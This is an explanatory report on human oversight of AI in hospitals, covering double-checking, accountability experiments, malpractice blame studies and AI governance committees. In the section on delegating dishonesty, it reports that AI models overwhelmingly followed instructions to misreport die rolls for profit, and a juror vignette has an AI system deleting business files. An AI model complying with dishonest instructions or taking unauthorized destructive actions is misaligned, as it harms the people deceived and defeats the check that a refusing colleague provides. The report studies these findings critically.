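In the fourth row, two relaxed checkers miss more errors than one careful checker would. The last row assumes that one error in five is hard to spot. Each checker misses half of the hard errors and none of the easy ones, so each still misses 10 percent overall, but they are more likely to miss the same errors. An organization that multiplied their miss rates would expect both checkers to miss 10 errors, but they would both miss 50.

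Checking independently therefore matters as much as checking carefully. A clinician who sees the AI system's answer before forming her own opinion is likely to share some of its mistakes. Asking her to record her opinion first would help, at least when she has the time and information to form one.

### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Nurses have double-checked medicines for decades, so the effects of a second check can be studied in real work at hospitals. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The researchers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other.

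Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always complied, but 92.5 percent of these doses got a primed check and only 1 percent an independent one. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check than without one, but the plausible range ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so the difference could easily have been chance. Few of these doses went without a full double check, so the comparison group was small.

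When the policy left the decision to them, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses, and the errors tended to be less serious. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, or those who chose to check may have been more careful or less busy. The study couldn't separate these explanations. Only 36 of the mandatory checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checks work.

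Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of nursing time for every 1,000 doses, which is a lot for a procedure with so little proven benefit.

Other research doesn't settle whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, only three of them randomized, found too little evidence to say that it does. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, however, links double-checking to a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses.

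The results may be mixed partly because people often skip most of the steps in a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise, clinicians typically performed one of the seven items in a double check. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent performed any of the other items.

People may check better when they check less often. In a survey of Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units* found that double-checking the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected errors better than double-checking every drug. Other differences between the units might explain this result, but the Institute for Safe Medication Practices also recommends selective, independent double checks, so that they don't become a ritual. A hospital using AI could likewise reserve independent double checks for the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm.

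### Making the checker answer for the result

One response to loafing is to make each checker accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with simulated flight tasks in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the automated aid.

In an earlier study of experienced pilots, *Automation bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Making staff feel accountable is much harder for an employer than announcing that they are.

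Accountability may help most when the automation is unreliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were held accountable.

What people have to account for also matters. They may have to answer for how things turned out (*outcome accountability*) or for how they reached the decision (*process accountability*). Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that people think most carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among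 teachers* predicts a similar effect for generative AI, and a weaker or more defensive response when the audience is punitive or cares only about outcomes. The paper presents these predictions as propositions and reports no results.

The distinction matters for AI because its errors may be rare. If an AI system is wrong once in 100 cases, a nurse who never checks it will get a good outcome 99 times, and outcome accountability will seldom reveal that she isn't checking. A reviewer who asks how she checked ten randomly chosen cases could find out much sooner.

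But an employer can easily monitor the wrong part of the process. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorize images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who got a second job at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also saw how often they changed their answers to match the AI.

| | AI reliance hidden | AI reliance visible |
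|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5 percent | 26.2 percent |
| Final accuracy | 79.1 percent | 76.4 percent |

The workers whose reliance was visible followed the AI less, which made them less accurate, and they didn't get better at deciding when to trust it. This happened even though they knew evaluators were told to judge them only on expected accuracy. It made no difference when the employer also reassured evaluators about the workers' track records.

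Their worry was justified. When Almog asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked each other down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking accurate partners. A hospital that published how often each doctor agreed with its AI might get the same result. Almog's evaluators saw a percentage and couldn't ask for an explanation, so their ratings were far from the process accountability that Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

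**Paying people to check** has also produced mixed results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people tend to accept AI recommendations when they have no suitable incentive to check them. Bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment should add the most value improved the combined performance of people and AI, but they made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

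In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for correct answers asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still almost never said "I don't know" when AI advice was available. That is a problem in a hospital, where a nurse who is unsure about an alert needs to say so before anyone else can help.

### When the AI is more accurate than its checker

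A checker who is less accurate than the AI can improve its results, but only by choosing well which answers to override. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A doctor corrects 30 of those errors but changes 95 of the 950 correct answers to wrong ones. The doctor has caught most of the AI's errors, but the number of errors has risen from 50 to 115.

Write *e* for the AI's error rate, *h* for the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and *f* for the share of its correct answers that the checker spoils. Checking reduces the number of errors only if:

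*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

In this example, the doctor would have to spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 correct answers, or about 3 percent. If the AI made only 10 errors and the doctor still corrected 60 percent of them, she could afford to spoil fewer than six of 990, or about 0.6 percent. So as the AI improves, the checker has to become more selective for checking to remain worthwhile. (This treats all errors as equally harmful. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary examinations to avoid one missed emergency.)

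Professionals often aren't selective enough about which AI advice they follow. Almog cites studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts that suggest they underuse AI recommendations. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized study in which physicians were biased toward a language model's advice even when it was wrong. The hospital has to find out which overrides were right, so a target for the number of overrides would be a poor way to measure oversight.

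Checkers are most useful when they have information the AI lacks. The nurse might be worse than the alert at predicting deterioration from laboratory results, but she can see that a patient looks gray or seems confused. Asking her to recheck the alert's calculations would waste that advantage. It would be better to ask what she has noticed at the bedside, and to let her call a doctor whether or not the alert goes off.

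### Delegating the dishonest part

A colleague can also act as a check by refusing to do something wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether this check remains when people delegate to AI. Participants privately observed die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report them.

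| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95 percent |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | About 75 percent |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50 percent |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | About 15 percent |

People cheated most often when they could ask for profit without stating the lie. The same could happen if a clinic manager told an AI system to "maximize billing" and never asked how it did so. Requiring explicit instructions would make it harder to avoid responsibility, although people who gave explicit rules still cheated more than those who did the reporting themselves.

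Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. They found no evidence that people asked the AI agents to cheat more than the humans. About half of the humans refused instructions to cheat fully, even though they would earn more by complying, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. But an employer that replaces a clerk with an AI system should still find out whether the system will follow dishonest instructions that the clerk would have refused.

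### Jobs with real penalties

Most participants in the checking experiments were students, and nobody would have been hurt if they missed a letter or a scratch. They also worked for an hour or two rather than years, and found targets far more often than many professionals do. About 10 percent of Cymek's images contained a target, whereas breast cancer screening finds three to five cancers in every 1,000 cases.

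It's hard to say whether people loaf more or less at work than in a laboratory. Laboratory participants usually assume that someone is observing them, so Cymek and colleagues suspect that people may loaf more in real jobs. But a nurse cares about her patients and could lose her license. Fear of losing it might make her check more carefully, or it might make her concentrate on proving that she checked. The nurses in the medication study, who had real patients and a strict policy, complied with the policy but almost never checked independently.

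Almog's workers had a real job, but the worst that could happen to them was missing out on another $20. None of the experiments described here varied how liability was split between worker and employer, so they can't show whether a nurse who bears 30 percent of it checks more than one who bears none.

Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a trial that comes closer. They plan to study separately how people's reliance on AI depends on who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Their plan also includes an outside analytics team responsible for monitoring and correcting the AI, similar to what the hospital would create by appointing someone to watch its alert.

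## How jurors and the public divide the blame

How carefully staff check an AI system may depend partly on whom they expect others to blame when it fails. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked ordinary people to judge hypothetical lawsuits.

### Overruling an AI system that was right

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his team asked more than 1,300 adults to judge a radiologist accused of malpractice. The radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after being treated too late. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of each case. One version left out AI. In the other four, the radiologist used an AI system that either found the problem or also missed it, and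 some participants learned how often the system made mistakes.

| Version of the brain bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56 percent |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50 percent |
| AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned its error rate | About 33 percent |
| AI found the bleed | 73 percent |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. Agreement from the AI helped the radiologist by only about six percentage points, while disagreement from the AI hurt by about 17 points. In the chest case, 79 percent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had been right. Participants could hold only the radiologist liable, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred to blame a hospital.

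Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and sympathize more with the radiologist once they learn that the AI makes mistakes. That makes sense when the radiologist has dismissed a correct warning, because the warning might have been one of many false alarms. It explains the drop from 50 to 33 percent less convincingly. Those participants learned how often the AI was wrong when it called a scan normal, and agreeing with an unreliable system is a weak excuse. They may instead have taken a low error rate to mean that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

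Error rates can help staff defend themselves, so a hospital that never measures the accuracy of its AI alerts deprives its nurses of evidence they might need in court.

On November 23, 2026, Bettelheim (2026) reported in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a lawsuit. The article's main figures, 72.9 and 78.7 percent, come from the 2025 experiment, so they are not new evidence of the effect.

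### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

In a new experiment in 2026, Bernstein's team tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants again read about a brain bleed that the AI correctly flagged and the radiologist missed. The patient then received a drug that made the injury worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

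The share of participants who decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care fell from 75 percent when the radiologist read the scan once to 53 percent when the radiologist read it twice. In the earlier experiment, 56 percent sided with the patient when there was no AI, so the second reading removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Again, participants could judge only the radiologist.

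The experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. It also doesn't show whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too. Encouragingly, though, the legally safer routine is also a more independent check.

Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time double reading takes against the lower legal risk. In many workplaces, the person on trial doesn't make that choice. A hospital that sets scan quotas too high to allow double reading saves money but leaves its radiologists more exposed to liability.

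### When people can blame the hospital

In the first study in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 299 people, nearly all in Britain, considered a patient's injury that involved a doctor alone, an AI system alone, or both. They rated how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action against it.

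The hospital's average responsibility rating was 4.67 when a doctor worked alone, 5.10 when a doctor worked with AI and 5.80 when the AI worked alone. Complaints and legal action followed the same order. So people blame the institution more when AI is involved, at least when asked about the institution.

The second study had 602 participants, mostly from Britain and the United States, and compared three ways for a doctor to work with AI. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes them. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task with limited oversight from the doctor. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces a result, which the doctor then reviews or builds on. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input.

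| Who did the work | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Many hospitals promise that a doctor will review the AI's output, but Choi and colleagues found that hospitals did not fare significantly better with this kind of sequential check than with AI working alone on any of the three measures. When the doctor and AI worked interactively, responsibility and complaints fell to about the level for a doctor alone. The effect on legal action was less clear and could have been due to chance.

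These ratings were all about the hospital, so it is unknown how the doctor's share of the blame changed. Participants who read about a closely involved doctor may have thought the injury was more excusable, or they may have blamed the doctor instead. This matters because Cambridge Judge Business School suggests, based on the research, that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital that describes its doctors as closely involved but gives them two minutes per case may protect its own reputation by putting them in a moral crumple zone.

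Surveys suggest that whom people hold responsible depends heavily on whether a doctor is involved. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 75 percent of parents and carers agreed that the hospital should be responsible for wrong results if it used AI without human supervision. When a doctor is involved, the public mostly holds the doctor responsible, according to earlier research summarized in *From Assistance to Autonomy*. Doctors more often point to developers and institutions. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently see physicians as more liable than the health systems that adopted the AI. The researchers thought this happens because people believe the human operator controls the technology.

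### Taking away the AI's share of the blame

Some people also blame the AI itself, which no court can order to pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where that blame goes when jurors have to give it to someone else. (This is a different team from the one that wrote *No One to Blame*.)

They recruited 199 American adults with college degrees through Prolific, a website for research participants. After training in the legal idea of fault, each participant judged two of four cases:

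- a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice;
- a harmful weight-loss plan;
- an author's manuscript that leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system;
- business files that an AI system deleted.

Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

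"Deployer" here means the company that offers the AI system to users, such as Microsoft with its Bing chatbot. Participants could therefore blame an organization, but the user was more like that organization's customer than like a nurse employed by a hospital.

In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame the company separately, since the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Others blamed the AI but added that its deployer was responsible for teaching it or setting its limits. Participants who thought that everyday AI systems could plan or feel pain were barely more likely to blame the AI, so believing that machines have minds doesn't explain much of why participants blamed it.

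Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They illustrate it with three participants who gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first round.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second round, participant P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
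| Second round, participant P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second round, participant P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

P167 gave all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so none of that blame went elsewhere. The other two need a definition, and Nguyen and colleagues use two definitions.

*Absolute leakage* assumes that the deployer should take over everything the AI did wrong. Any increase for the victim and the user then counts as leakage. If *a* is the AI's original share and Δ is the change in a party's share, the total is:

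Δ(victim) + Δ(user) = *a* − Δ(deployer)

P099 leaked 2 + 6 = 8 points by this measure, and P033 leaked 15 + 10 = 25.

*Proportional leakage* allows for people who simply scale up the remaining shares until they add up to 100 again. It multiplies each original share *s* by the same factor and counts only what the victim and the user receive beyond that:

expected share = 100 × *s* / (100 − *a*)

With 15 points to redistribute, the expected shares are about 11.8 for the victim, 47.1 for the deployer and 41.2 for the user. P099's answers match these shares after rounding, so they show no leakage. P033's answers still show leakage of about 17 points.

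To avoid counting tiny changes, Nguyen and colleagues ignored deviations of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger. They found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. They found proportional leakage in 26 of 95, or 27 percent. (They had to drop two judgments that put all the fault on the AI, because nothing was left to scale up.)

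The 73 percent figure depends on a view about what jurors ought to do, and there are good arguments for that view. An employer answers for its employee's whole share of the fault, and a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing the employee with software. But a participant like P099 wasn't looking for a person to blame. When a defendant can't pay and American courts have to spread its share among the others, they usually do so much as P099 did.

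The 27 percent figure is therefore better evidence that people shift the AI's blame onto whoever was nearby. Even this may be too high, because some participants may have changed their minds, and there was no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still available. Participants didn't blame the AI in most judgments, so the 26 cases are only about 7 percent of all the judgments that passed the attention checks.

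### Letting the victim collect from the deployer

Leakage costs victims money when they are assigned part of the blame, and when another part goes to a user who can't pay. Suppose the author's loss is 100,000 dollars and the court follows P033's answers under several liability, where each defendant pays only its own share. The author loses 25,000 dollars for being partly at fault, and can collect 30,000 from the deployer and 45,000 from the user. If the user can't pay, the author ends up with 30,000. Under P167's answers, the author would have collected 55,000 from the deployer alone.

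Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to the usual rule of several liability. Joint and several liability would apply when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible injury. Under P033's answers, the author could collect 75,000 dollars from the deployer, however poor the user was. Nevada and Oregon make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

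The exception would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, which happened in 24 percent of the judgments that had blamed the AI. Nor would it help if the jury found the deployer blameless, as the participant who saw no reason to blame the company might. Because the exception applies to careless users as well as deployers, a user could also be left with the whole debt if the deployer went bankrupt.

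Jurors might also abuse such a rule by finding a blameless but rich company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught two-thirds of the participants a rule under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payment, and showed everyone what each party would owe. Joint and several liability raised the chance of finding the deployer at fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise. Across all four rules tested, verdicts that favored the victim became 3.9 points more common.

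The few participants who crossed a threshold rarely admitted that it was the reason for their change. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 percent, the level at which the deployer would have to pay the other parties' shares as well. To explain the change, the participant assumed that the company had given the user reason to think the manuscript would be safe, but nothing in the case description supported this.

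So the rule probably wouldn't distort many verdicts. But the participants did not know whether the user could pay, whereas real jurors may guess that a hospital has insurance and a nurse does not.

Blame that shifts from a hospital to its own employee matters less to an injured patient, because the hospital already has to pay the employee's share. The shift may even make the hospital liable for more. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury put 45 percent of the fault on an employer and 19 percent on its employee. The court added the two, and the 64 percent total passed the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. The employee could still face discipline.

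### Whether the penalty makes staff defer

If jurors punish a doctor more for overruling a correct AI system than for following a wrong one, doctors have a reason to defer to it. Bernstein's brain bleed case fits this description, because 73 percent sided against a radiologist who overruled the AI when it was correct and 50 percent sided against one who made the same mistake as the AI.

But the pressure is mostly toward more testing. When the AI flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist, ordering another test is the safe choice. It is also the safe choice when the AI finds nothing and the radiologist suspects a bleed, because a patient whose bleed was caught has much less to sue over. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this defensive medicine, which costs money and makes patients anxious. A nurse would likewise have a strong legal reason to respond whenever the alert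 goes off. But she would have no extra reason to look at a patient when it doesn't, which is when the patient in the alert case needed her.

Experiments on treatment decisions had similar results. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In the story, a doctor consults the hospital's usual AI system about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. They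 did not rate the hospital, although it had chosen the AI.

The AI's influence is easiest to see by comparing doctors who gave the same dose:

| Participants | Dose the doctor gave | Rating if the AI recommended that dose | Rating if the AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American adults | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
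| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | About 6.1 | 5.31 |

The doctor did better with the AI's support in all six comparisons, and four of the differences were statistically significant. However, when the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally. A doctor who rejects unusual advice is falling back on standard care, which seems to make up for contradicting the AI. The legal pressure to defer is therefore weaker when an AI recommends something unusual, which is when a doctor most needs to feel free to refuse.

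These experiments measure how people judge doctors. There is little evidence on whether doctors change their behavior in response. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with fake AI results, 12 of which were wrong. Sometimes the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and sometimes they believed it would be deleted.

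| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the 8 healthy patients the AI flagged | 51.4 percent | 80.5 percent | 86.0 percent |
| Missed cancers among the 4 the AI called normal | 2.7 percent | 26.7 percent | 33.0 percent |

Radiologists were slightly more likely to go along with an AI's false alarm when their disagreement would be permanently recorded. The difference for missed cancers could have been due to chance. Most of the deference appeared even when the radiologists thought nobody would see the AI's answer, so fear of a lawsuit can't be the main cause. The study analyzed only five radiologists, and a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two X-ray readings out of 40. But the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and couldn't be sued, so a real record might affect them more.

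Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied how responsibility was divided. They gave 96 doctors in China ten written cases to diagnose with advice from GPT-5.2. One group read that they were fully responsible for the result, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group received reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and a control group received no statement about responsibility.

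| Statement about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2 percent |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6 percent |
| Shared equally with developers | 49.6 percent |
| Reminder at each disagreement | 71.7 percent |

Full responsibility didn't make doctors more accurate. There is also no sign that it made them defer to the AI, since they agreed with it less often than doctors who shared responsibility. Equal sharing may have reduced accuracy, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance, and it clearly left doctors' confidence less in line with how often they were right. The reminders worked best, but they may have helped by making doctors stop and think again. The experiment had 24 doctors in each group and no real penalties, so it justifies testing such reminders in hospitals but not yet relying on them. It also didn't test how doctors behave when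 they share responsibility with the hospital that employs them.

### From an online story to a courtroom

Participants in these studies read a short account and answer alone. A real jury hears witnesses and has to discuss its verdict, so 73 percent of participants siding with a patient does not mean the patient has a 73 percent chance of winning.

Expert witnesses could change the results most. In an American malpractice trial, each side hires experts, and the radiologist's expert would probably explain how often the AI raises false alarms. The 2025 experiment suggests this would reduce the penalty. German courts usually appoint an independent expert whose opinion is often decisive, so Tacconelli and colleagues included German physicians. These physicians rated the doctor's decisions about two-thirds of a point higher than American adults did.

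The stories also begin with an injury, so they leave out the injuries that AI may prevent. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 100 brain bleeds over many years and every patient sues. If 56 percent win, the radiologist loses 56 cases. Now suppose that with AI the radiologist misses only 60, and the AI flagged half of them. At the rates in Bernstein's experiment, the radiologist would lose about 22 of the 30 cases the AI flagged and 15 of the 30 it missed, for a total of 37. The radiologist is more likely to lose a case if the AI flagged the bleed, but would still lose fewer cases overall with the AI than without it.

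AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that most radiology malpractice suits never reach a trial. Jurors' attitudes can still affect these cases, because lawyers consider what a jury might do when deciding whether to take a case and how much to settle for. A record showing that the AI was right and the doctor overruled it would probably raise the settlement.

Settlements also affect which defendants appear before a jury. In *Darling*, *Misericordia* and *Taylor*, the doctor settled, and the remaining dispute was with a hospital or a manufacturer. By contrast, the doctor was the only defendant in the experiments on radiologists. None of these experiments asked people to divide fault between a hospital and the staff member who used the AI, as a jury would have to if both went to trial.

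## How institutional AI committees have performed

A hospital can correct or withdraw a failing AI system only if somebody there knows how well it works. Many hospitals have given an AI committee the job of finding this out. There is good evidence that these committees exist, but much less that they make patients safer.

### What hospitals say about their own oversight

In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey on information technology, 71 percent of hospitals reported having *predictive AI* built into their electronic record systems. Predictive AI estimates risks such as sepsis or a fall. The alert that failed the nurse's patient is one example.

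Hospitals that used predictive AI could name more than one body as accountable for evaluating it:

| Accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66 percent |
| Heads of divisions or departments | 60 percent |
| A more general committee, such as one for clinical decision support | 56 percent |
| A designated senior executive | 55 percent |
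| Information technology staff | 41 percent |
| None of these | 3 percent |

Altogether, 74 percent of hospitals named several bodies, and 38 percent named at least four.

The survey also covered whether hospitals had evaluated their models with their own data. Testing for bias means checking, for example, whether a model raises more false alarms for patients of one race than another.

| Type of evaluation | Did it for at least a few models | Did it for all or most models | Didn't know |
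|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82 percent | 71 percent | 15 percent |
| Bias | 74 percent | 57 percent | 21 percent |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79 percent | 58 percent | 18 percent |

Almost no hospital said that it did no monitoring. But 18 percent didn't know, even though hospitals were instructed to pass the survey to whoever knew most about their information technology. In a large organization, that person might work far away from those who do the monitoring. Others in this group may do no monitoring.

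Hospitals are improving. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63 to 71 percent, and for bias from 44 to 57 percent. Small hospitals lag behind, and independent hospitals lag much further:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65 percent | 52 percent | 53 percent |
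| 100 to 399 beds | 75 percent | 61 percent | 61 percent |
| 400 beds or more | 74 percent | 61 percent | 65 percent |
| Independent | 41 percent | 31 percent | 38 percent |
| Part of a group | 76 percent | 62 percent | 62 percent |

A small hospital that belongs to a group can probably borrow the group's analysts, which would explain why independence matters more than size.

These figures may make hospitals' oversight look better than it is, because only 51 percent of hospitals answered the survey. The analysts weighted the answers to reflect the country's mix of hospitals by size, ownership and region, but weighting can't correct the bias if hospitals with poor oversight were less likely to answer. These questions also didn't cover what the evaluations found, or whether anyone switched off a model as a result.

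### Four accountable bodies, or none

It may be a good sign that so many hospitals name several accountable bodies. Banks often divide oversight of their financial models among front-line managers, risk managers and internal auditors, who are called the "three lines of defense". This division works because each group has a different task. For the hospital alert, a department head could count the patients it missed, the AI committee could decide whether it stays on, and an auditor could check that both had done their jobs.

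But a hospital would give the same survey answer if it sent one monthly report to four bodies and each assumed that another was reading it. In experiments, people checked least when they were busy and could see a reliable partner's results. Members of hospital committees are usually busy.

A hospital can find out which arrangement it has by asking each body what it would do if this month's count of missed patients didn't arrive. If the department head would produce the count and the committee would demand it, the hospital has more than one layer of review. If all four bodies would wait to hear from someone else, nobody is responsible for the task. The survey can't distinguish between these two kinds of hospital, and its published results don't compare monitoring rates between hospitals with one accountable body and those with several.

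### Generative AI arrives before the checks

*Generative AI* produces new text or images, such as a draft of a doctor's notes. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey to see which hospitals had adopted it. In 2024, 31.5 percent of hospitals had it in their record systems, and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year. If those hospitals kept to their plans, more than half of hospitals had it by the end of 2025.

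Some of these hospitals had little practice in evaluating AI. Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three types of evaluation each hospital did for most or all of its predictive models. About 47 percent did all three, and 33 percent did none. Based on their figures, about 23 percent of hospitals using both predictive and generative AI did none.

Hospitals' choice of record-system supplier explains who adopted generative AI first better than caution does. About 49 percent of hospitals with systems from Epic, the largest supplier, already used it, compared with 16 percent of those with systems from Oracle. When a supplier adds AI to a system the hospital already owns, adoption can be very easy, and the hospital's committee may never receive a proposal to review.

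Generative AI is also harder to evaluate. A hospital can eventually check a sepsis alert against whether the patient had sepsis. But an AI-drafted note can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an allergy, and the omission may not matter until another doctor relies on the note months later.

### Inside four committees

**UW Health**, the University of Wisconsin's health system, first set up a separate working group for each AI tool. The groups had the right experts, but nobody oversaw all the tools together. In *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) describe the committee they helped create to fix this.

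Anyone who wants to introduce a clinical AI tool at UW Health must first bring it to the committee, which appoints a sub-committee for that tool. The sub-committee tests the tool on the health system's own patients, completes the form needed for approval, and keeps meeting afterward to monitor the tool. Under this arrangement, the people who approved the hospital alert would still have been responsible for counting its misses a year later.

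The committee doesn't review purely financial models, and it doesn't necessarily review AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI that is built into a larger product and not marketed as an algorithm. That could be a serious gap, since 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from the supplier of their record system.

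By August 2022, the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. The tool it chose not to deploy had performed poorly before anyone used it in patient care. The retired tools had worked properly but were no longer needed. One predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. The department then became so busy that it increased its staff every day, and the predictions stopped being useful.

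Liao and colleagues argue that the retirements and the replacement of some models with better ones prove that the monitoring works. These changes do show that somebody was paying attention after approval. But the paper reports no case of the committee withdrawing a tool because it had begun to fail patients, which is what the hospital in the alert case needed to do.

**Duke University's health system** requires its AI tools to pass several checkpoints and had 52 models under this oversight when it described the process, according to Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. That total doesn't show how many models Duke refused or withdrew.

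The Duke institute that develops new tools is separate from the oversight process. Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating health system innovation*, report that the institute received more than 600 proposals between 2013 and 2021 and supported more than 85 projects. Every project needs approval from a leader who controls resources, such as a hospital president or division head, so a tool has a sponsor with a budget from the beginning.

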